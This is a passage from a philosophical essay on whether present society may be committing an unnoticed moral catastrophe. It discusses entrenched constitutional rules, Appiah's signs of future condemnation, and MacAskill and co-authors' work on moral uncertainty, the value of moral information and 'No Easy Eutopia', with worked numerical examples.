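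The original Constitution is a harder case for Danaher. Until 1808 it barred any amendment that would have let Congress stop the import of slaves, so here the rigid rule protected a moral catastrophe. But the protection had an expiry date, and Congress banned these imports from 1 January 1808, the first day it could, which gives Williams an excellent example of a sunset clause.

The difference between good and bad rigid rules seems to be what happens if the rule is mistaken. Keeping the ban on slavery would do nobody grave harm even if the ban were somehow a mistake, whereas the Corwin Amendment, if slavery was wrong, would have condemned millions of people to it. Applied to a whole society, Matheson's second condition implies that the society can safely entrench a ban when it knows that obeying the ban wrongs nobody. Prohibition falls in between, because nobody is wronged by their own sobriety,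 but enforcing the ban restricted people's freedom and enriched criminals. The states repealed it in 1933, less than fourteen years after it took effect, so the supermajority requirement only delayed the correction.

The wording of the Thirteenth Amendment also matters, because it still allows forced labour as a punishment for crime. Even if such labour is wrong, the amendment does not stop a state from ending it in its own prisons. The Corwin Amendment, by contrast, would have stopped Congress from ending slavery. A rule that sets a minimum standard leaves room for moral progress, unlike a rule against reform.

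On many disputed questions either answer could be a serious mistake, and flexibility then speeds up changes for the worse as well as for the better. In Vilaça and Karasinski's (2023) *Interview with John Danaher on axiological futurism*, Danaher compares the Irish constitution, which a simple majority of voters can amend, with the American one, which has not changed substantially for decades. He says countries with flexible constitutions are more open to changes in values. In 1983 Irish voters wrote into their constitution a right to life for the unborn equal to the mother's, and in 2018 they removed it. Whichever side is right about abortion, an easily amended constitution helped a majority make a serious mistake in one of these votes and the right choice in the other.

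### Looking for the wrong in advance

In his later work *Axiological Futurism*, Danaher calls for a systematic study of the values that future societies could hold. One reason, for which he cites Williams, is that our present morality may be mistaken and we might like to anticipate future progress. People who are sure that present values are correct also have a reason to study the alternatives, because they will want to guard against them. Danaher hopes to map the possibilities and does not claim to predict which will come about. The number of possibilities is very large. In the interview, he recalls that the anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry and the philosopher Mark Alfano started from seven types of cooperation and counted just over 2,000 possible moral systems, and that combining the types would produce many more.

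Danaher and Hopster then wrote *The normative significance of future moral revolutions* (2022), which sets out eight ways the prospect of further moral upheaval might bear on what we think and do now. They don't defend any of the eight, but argue that the responses vary with how certain we are and what else we believe about ethics. This is a more patient treatment of the problem than the 2019 dilemma.

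A forecast of people's values would not by itself show what we are doing wrong. In *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change*, Danaher and Sætra (2023) describe six ways technology alters moral beliefs and practices, including by giving people new options and shifting the balance of power between them. Williams's dolphin-safe net would be a new option, and fishermen might find it easier to admit that killing dolphins is wrong once they could earn a living without doing it. But a new technology could just as well make a bad practice more convenient and easier to excuse.

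The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah took a more direct approach in a 2010 *Washington Post* column, asking what future generations will condemn us for. He proposed three signs of such a practice. First, people have already heard the arguments against it. Crisis Magazine's *What's headed to history's dustbin?* (2010) reports his example that the case against slavery had been around for centuries. Second, its defenders offer no moral argument and appeal to tradition or necessity, for instance by asking how anyone could grow cotton without slaves. Third, its supporters avoid learning facts that would force them to face what they are part of, which resembles the "affected" ignorance that Moody-Adams describes.

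The signs are useful but unreliable. Some defenders of slavery did offer moral arguments, including Aristotle and Senator John C. Calhoun, who in 1837 called American slavery "a positive good". Drinking alcohol arguably showed all three signs in the years before Prohibition, yet most people today do not condemn it. First Things' *Moral Blind Spots* uses the contrast between Prohibition and slavery to argue that Appiah missed the main point, that the great wrongs of the past denied the human value of some group of people. This test fits slavery and the Holocaust well but helps less with present disputes, because people disagree about whether a fetus has human value, and a test limited to human beings cannot identify wrongs done to animals.

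Appiah's signs also can't reveal a wrong that nobody has yet criticised, so they would have been no use to the ancient slave-owner in Rosen's example. They can help us choose which known candidates to examine first. Appiah suggested prisons, industrial meat production, damage to the environment, and the isolation of old people in institutions. Prisons and meat are also on Williams's list. The isolation of old people is a further reason to hesitate over Williams's willingness to spend less on the old and dying.

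## Later uses by MacAskill and his co-authors

The philosopher William MacAskill has twice worked with others on ideas close to Williams's. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord 2020) argues from past atrocities that the world should put far more effort into moral philosophy. *Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025), a series of essays for the research group Forethought, includes one by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse on how a rich and free society could lose most of its potential through a moral mistake that nobody notices.

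The 2020 book ends with an induction much like Williams's. Every past generation committed tremendous wrongs because of false moral views, so it would be "extremely surprising" if ours were the first with even broadly the right ones. MacAskill and his colleagues accept that slavery, the subjection of women and the Holocaust partly served the interests of people in power, but think common beliefs about whose interests counted helped make them possible. Their bibliography lists a 2013 paper by Williams but not his 2015 article, so this is a parallel argument, not a reply to him. It faces the same objections, for instance that past societies copied one another's mistakes. Its conclusion is also stronger than Williams needs. A society could get morality broadly right and still commit one enormous wrong, and the record of past atrocities is better evidence of one such wrong than of wholesale moral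 error.

MacAskill and his co-authors infer that humanity's greatest priority may be to work out what matters most. They estimate that the world spends at most about $60 billion a year on moral questions, or less than 0.05 per cent of its income. They answer the worry that philosophy changes nothing by pointing to a few philosophers who have had enormous influence: Locke, Mill, Marx and Singer. These examples show that philosophy can change the world, but not that it does so for the better. Governments acting in Marx's name killed millions of people, and Danaher's doubt that freer inquiry reliably improves morals applies here too.

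The book also gives three reasons to hold contested moral views less firmly. The first is that ethics is difficult. One mistake about how to weigh an intuition against a theory's simplicity can overturn a whole position, and upbringing and self-interest bias people in ways they rarely notice. The second is that people who are equally intelligent and have thought about a question for equally long still disagree. The third is that people are overconfident. In experiments, people who said they were 98 per cent certain of something were wrong about 30 per cent of the time.

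Overconfidence could greatly affect Williams's disjunctive argument, which starts from a reader who is 95 per cent sure that each of 15 practices is acceptable. If the practices were independent and such readers were right only 70 per cent of the time, the chance of at least one catastrophe would rise from 54 per cent to over 99 per cent. MacAskill and colleagues have to infer moral overconfidence from overconfidence about other things, because nobody can look up the answers to moral questions. Moral overconfidence would also affect campaigners who feel sure that a practice is monstrous.

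### What moral knowledge is worth

MacAskill and colleagues think that, when moral theories can be compared, people should choose the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness. An option's choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for it according to a given moral theory. Its expected choiceworthiness is the average across theories, weighted by the person's credence in each.

This also gives a way to measure the value of moral research. The value of moral information is the expected choiceworthiness of the decision one will make after learning it, minus that of the decision one would make now. Economists value a weather forecast in the same way. An ice-cream seller gains nothing from a forecast if they would rent a beach stall regardless.

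Suppose the head of a foundation has $10 million to give away. She can spend it on bed nets against malaria, which she expects to provide a year of healthy life for every $100, or 100,000 years in all. Or she can fund campaigns to get laying hens out of cages, where every $100 gives 3,800 hens a year outside a cage. She is 99 per cent sure that this has no moral value, but she gives 1 per cent credence to a view on which a year outside a cage for one hen is worth a hundredth of a year of healthy human life. On that view, the grant for hens is worth 3.8 million years. Its expected value is 1 per cent of that, or 38,000 years, so she should buy the bed nets.

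Suppose she could find out for certain which view is right. There is a 99 per cent chance that she would learn that cages don't matter, in which case she would buy the bed nets as planned and gain nothing from the answer. If she learned that they do matter, which has a 1 per cent chance, she would switch to the hens and do 3.7 million years' more good. Her expected gain is therefore 37,000 years. Since a year costs her $100, she should be willing to pay up to $3.7 million for the answer.

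The costs in this example are realistic, but the result depends on the credences, which are invented. If her credence in the hens were 0.001, the answer would be worth only $370,000. No one can buy certainty about ethics, either. She could read the philosophical literature to see which side has the better arguments, but the value of doing so depends on how often the literature is right.

| How often the literature is right | Chance that it favours the hens | Her credence in the hens if it does | Value of reading it |
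|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 100% | $3.7 million |
| 90% | 10.8% | 8.3% | $2.3 million |
| 75% | 25.5% | 2.9% | $0.3 million |
| 70% | 30.4% | 2.3% | nothing |

She should switch to the hens only if her credence in them rises above about 2.6 per cent. If the literature is right less than about 73 per cent of the time, it can't raise her credence that far, so she has no reason to pay for it.

It is hard to say whether moral philosophy is that reliable. MacAskill and colleagues suggest looking at how often study has changed people's minds. They credit the philosopher Christian Tarsney with the objection that these changes may only show that new arguments impress people too easily. They reply that people also cling to views they should give up. Both points are plausible, but neither gives a figure for the table.

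The calculation also assumes that the foundation's head will act on what she learns. If her trustees would veto any grant for hens, learning the truth about hens would be worth nothing to her. Societies are often in that position, as Williams's dolphin example showed.

The method's main limitation is that it works only for wrongs that people already suspect. The foundation's head knows that hens live in cages and can put a number on her doubt, but nobody can do that for a wrong that no one has thought of. In a review of *Moral Uncertainty*, Rosenqvist (2024) asks a related question about what kind of moral information a decision can use. His example is the claim that we should sometimes treat humans and animals differently, depending on the context. This is too vague to use for ranking options, and Rosenqvist thinks that anyone who believes it should either make it more precise or ignore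 it in practice. The belief that our society is probably doing something terrible is just as vague. It gives us a reason to look for possible wrongs, but we can't use it to decide what to do about any of them.

### Why hedging is harder than it looks

Rosenqvist also gives an example of how moral uncertainty might change what people do. His neighbours once wanted to kill a family of harmless brown rats that lived nearby. They saw nothing wrong in this, because they were sure that rats had no moral standing. Suppose they were 99.9 per cent sure. They would never have put out poisoned bait with a 0.1 per cent chance of killing a child, and killing a creature with a 0.1 per cent chance of moral standing seems comparable. Other philosophers have used the same reasoning against eating meat and abortion.

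MacAskill and colleagues agree that people should take such risks into account, but they think the usual arguments are too simple. The case for vegetarianism, for example, rests on the assumption that a vegetarian dinner is morally safe, an assumption that Matheson's principle of moral caution also requires. But people who buy beef cause farmers to raise more cattle. Under total utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise the sum of wellbeing, creating animals with happy lives is good, so not buying the beef may be wrong.

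Avoiding meat can also cost money that could have saved lives. In 2016 the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated that about $3,200 could do as much good as saving a life. Spending an extra $1.53 a week on food would add up to that much over forty years. MacAskill and colleagues still think the argument against eating factory-farmed chicken is basically right, because on almost any reasonable view those birds' lives are not worth living.

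Comparing the stakes on different moral views is also difficult. Suppose that ordinary morality gives human welfare 10,000 times the weight of animal welfare, and that a rival view gives them equal weight. The rival view might hold that animals matter 10,000 times more than we thought, or that humans matter 10,000 times less. In the book's example, a man called Harry enjoys chicken more than vegetables. On the book's figures, he should stop eating chicken if he has a credence of just 0.9 per cent in the version that raises the value of animals, but he needs a credence of nearly 99 per cent if he takes seriously only the version that lowers the value of humans. Rosenqvist's comparison between a rat and a child raises the same problem, because rats might have moral standing and still matter far less than children.

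Williams already thought that hedging could not protect a society from every mistake. These cases suggest that even hedges that look easy depend on disputed moral judgments. But they don't support carrying on as before. MacAskill and colleagues strongly suspect that a careful calculation would lead to a conclusion quite different from the usual positions.

### Catastrophe as lost value

In the 2025 essay "No Easy Eutopia", Moorhouse and MacAskill cite Williams and state outright that we are living through a moral catastrophe. But they use the term differently, to mean a sufficiently large loss of value, which need not involve wrongdoing or widespread responsibility. They argue that people with very different moral outlooks should all see such a loss today.

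| Moral outlook | What its adherents would find catastrophic today |
|---|---|
| Most religious views | Most people follow the wrong faith or none |
| Conservative morality | Sex before marriage, falling marriage and birth rates, gambling, drug use |
| Opposition to abortion | Over 70 million abortions a year, more than 100 times the number of homicides |
| Cosmopolitanism | Millions of children dying of easily preventable diseases; closed borders |
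| Environmentalism | Climate change, ruined ecosystems, loss of species |
| Communism and some forms of socialism | Capitalism, extreme inequality, alienated workers |

Several of these outlooks contradict one another, so they can't all be right about what is going wrong. But the table shows that few people, given their values, can think the present world is close to ideal. Williams attempted a harder argument, because he asked readers to imagine that their own side had already won.

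The new definition avoids the problem about blame that Rosen's example of the ancient slave-owner raised for Williams, because slavery was a great loss of value whether or not anyone was to blame for it. The argument also no longer depends on moral realism. MacAskill points out that people who deny objective moral facts can still worry that the future will fall short of what they would want after careful reflection.

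However, a society can suffer one kind of catastrophe without the other. A society of a hundred billion happy people might enslave a million of its members every year. Williams would call that a moral catastrophe, but each year's new victims would be only one person in 100,000, and the loss of value may be comparatively small. Another society might treat everyone well but never leave the solar system. If it is good to create as many happy lives as possible, this society would lose nearly all the value it could have had. Williams lists failures towards future generations among our possible wrongs, but it is hard to see its members as similar to slaveholders.

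The change also weakens the support from history. Williams's inductive argument draws on societies that enslaved, tortured and killed, and their record is a reason to expect more wrongs of that kind. It is much weaker evidence about whether a future society will fall far short of the best it could have been.

### Would wealth and freedom be enough?

Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion wonderfully happy people live as they please without harming others. War has ended, nature has recovered, and animals and artificial minds suffer very little. Someone with the opposing view, whom they call an easygoing liberal, would say that this is about as good as a world can get, because if people are rich and free to live the lives they want, it doesn't much matter which lives they choose.

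They reply that people in such a world could still make an enormous mistake without noticing. One example is the treatment of digital beings, minds that run on computers and might one day far outnumber humans. If people own these beings as they now own software, the beings might live much worse lives than they could have had, or die in vast numbers when their owners switch them off. Owning them might be wrong even if they enjoy their work. Giving them full rights could also be a mistake, because they might multiply so fast that they soon outvoted humans. That would be a disaster if human values have special importance. There may be no safe option, as with Williams's choice between too many wars and too few.

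Refuting the easygoing liberal with this example is harder than it seems, because common-sense utopia already excludes most of the suffering. The loss has to lie in something subtler, such as the wrong of ownership or the better lives that digital beings could have had.

To explain how one flaw could do so much damage, Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of a future may be the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. In their toy model, five independent factors each take a random value between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 0.5, but their product averages about 0.03. The top 0.1 per cent of futures score about 0.48 or more, so the average future achieves less than 7 per cent of what is feasible.

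The result depends on multiplying the five factors, since averaging them in the same calculation would give about 58 per cent. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare the future to a life that goes well in every way except for chronic pain or severe depression, which may be far from the best life possible. But that person's friendships and achievements still have some value, and multiplying by a number close to zero would make them count for almost nothing.

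They also use gambles to measure value. A future is less than half as good as the best feasible one if a fifty-fifty gamble between the best feasible future and extinction would be better. If they are right, many futures that seem truly wonderful would be worse, even if guaranteed, than a 60 per cent chance of a near-ideal future and a 40 per cent chance of extinction. They concede that this is counterintuitive, and they don't say anyone should take such a gamble.

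They accept the result because most precise theories of value seem to lead to it. If value grows in proportion to the resources people use well, a utopia confined to our galaxy achieves about one part in 20 billion of the value possible. Other theories limit how much value good things can add. If such a theory counts bad things separately, a tiny proportion of them can spoil an otherwise excellent future.

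Moorhouse and MacAskill find only a narrow class of theories that would support the easygoing liberal. These theories put a low ceiling on the difference humanity can make, and subtract the bad from the good before applying that ceiling. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this implausible, because in a vast civilisation a tiny shift in the balance of good and bad could then turn a worthless future into a near-ideal one. An easygoing liberal can reply that many people will be more confident that common-sense utopia is preferable to a 40 per cent risk of extinction than they are in any theory about ceilings. Those people may reasonably conclude that the theories are mistaken.

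### Would people come to agree?

People might still reach a near-ideal future if they knew what to aim for. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, cite possible ongoing moral catastrophes as a reason to build AI that does moral philosophy. Moorhouse and MacAskill, in their companion essay "Convergence and Compromise", say AI will very probably come to reason about ethics better than any human. But they doubt that this would lead everyone to the same view, or make people act on it.

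MacAskill and his co-authors argue that much of today's moral agreement is about things useful for almost any purpose, such as health and wealth. Once everyone has plenty of both, people who think the best life is unbroken bliss will want a very different world from people who value friendship and achievement. If there are objective moral truths, they may seem so alien that people ignore them or prefer not to learn them. If there are none, people who start from different values have little reason to reach the same moral views.

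They don't think past moral progress settles the matter either. Many oppressed groups won their rights by protesting, but the roughly 200 million chickens slaughtered each day can't protest, and designers could create digital minds that never complain.

Moorhouse and MacAskill report that a surprising number of early readers were more optimistic, and thought even a global dictator would, under the right conditions, have a good chance of working out what is truly valuable and bringing it about. Others expected that after long reflection they would still want other people to get what those people want, which would make agreement easier. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that reflection might change everyone beyond recognition, so counting on shared values afterwards is like being six years old and sure that a classmate will be your best friend for ever.

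Moorhouse and MacAskill put more hope in trade. If most people wanted a common-sense utopia and a minority wanted as many happy lives as possible, the majority could take our galaxy and the minority could take the others. Each side would get nearly everything it wanted. Such a trade could fail if a few people held all the power, or if some groups extorted concessions by threatening to do things that others abhor. MacAskill used to think that the future, if humanity survives, would on average achieve less than 1 per cent of its potential value, but he now puts the figure at 5 to 10 per cent.

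These doubts weaken the case MacAskill and his co-authors made in 2020 for moral research, because discoveries are worth less if most people won't act on them. But the possibility of trade restores some of the discoveries' value, since even a small group that learned the truth could bargain for what matters.

MacAskill also argues against leaving these questions to our wiser successors, because people may soon make decisions that are very hard to reverse, such as who may claim resources in space. He admits that it is unclear how much anyone can do about this now, and regards that as the best argument against his project. He thinks we have almost no idea what the best future would look like, so he wants a society that can still steer itself towards a good outcome, rather than one built to a particular ideal. One of his suggestions is to make commitments explicitly temporary, much as Williams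 recommended sunset clauses.
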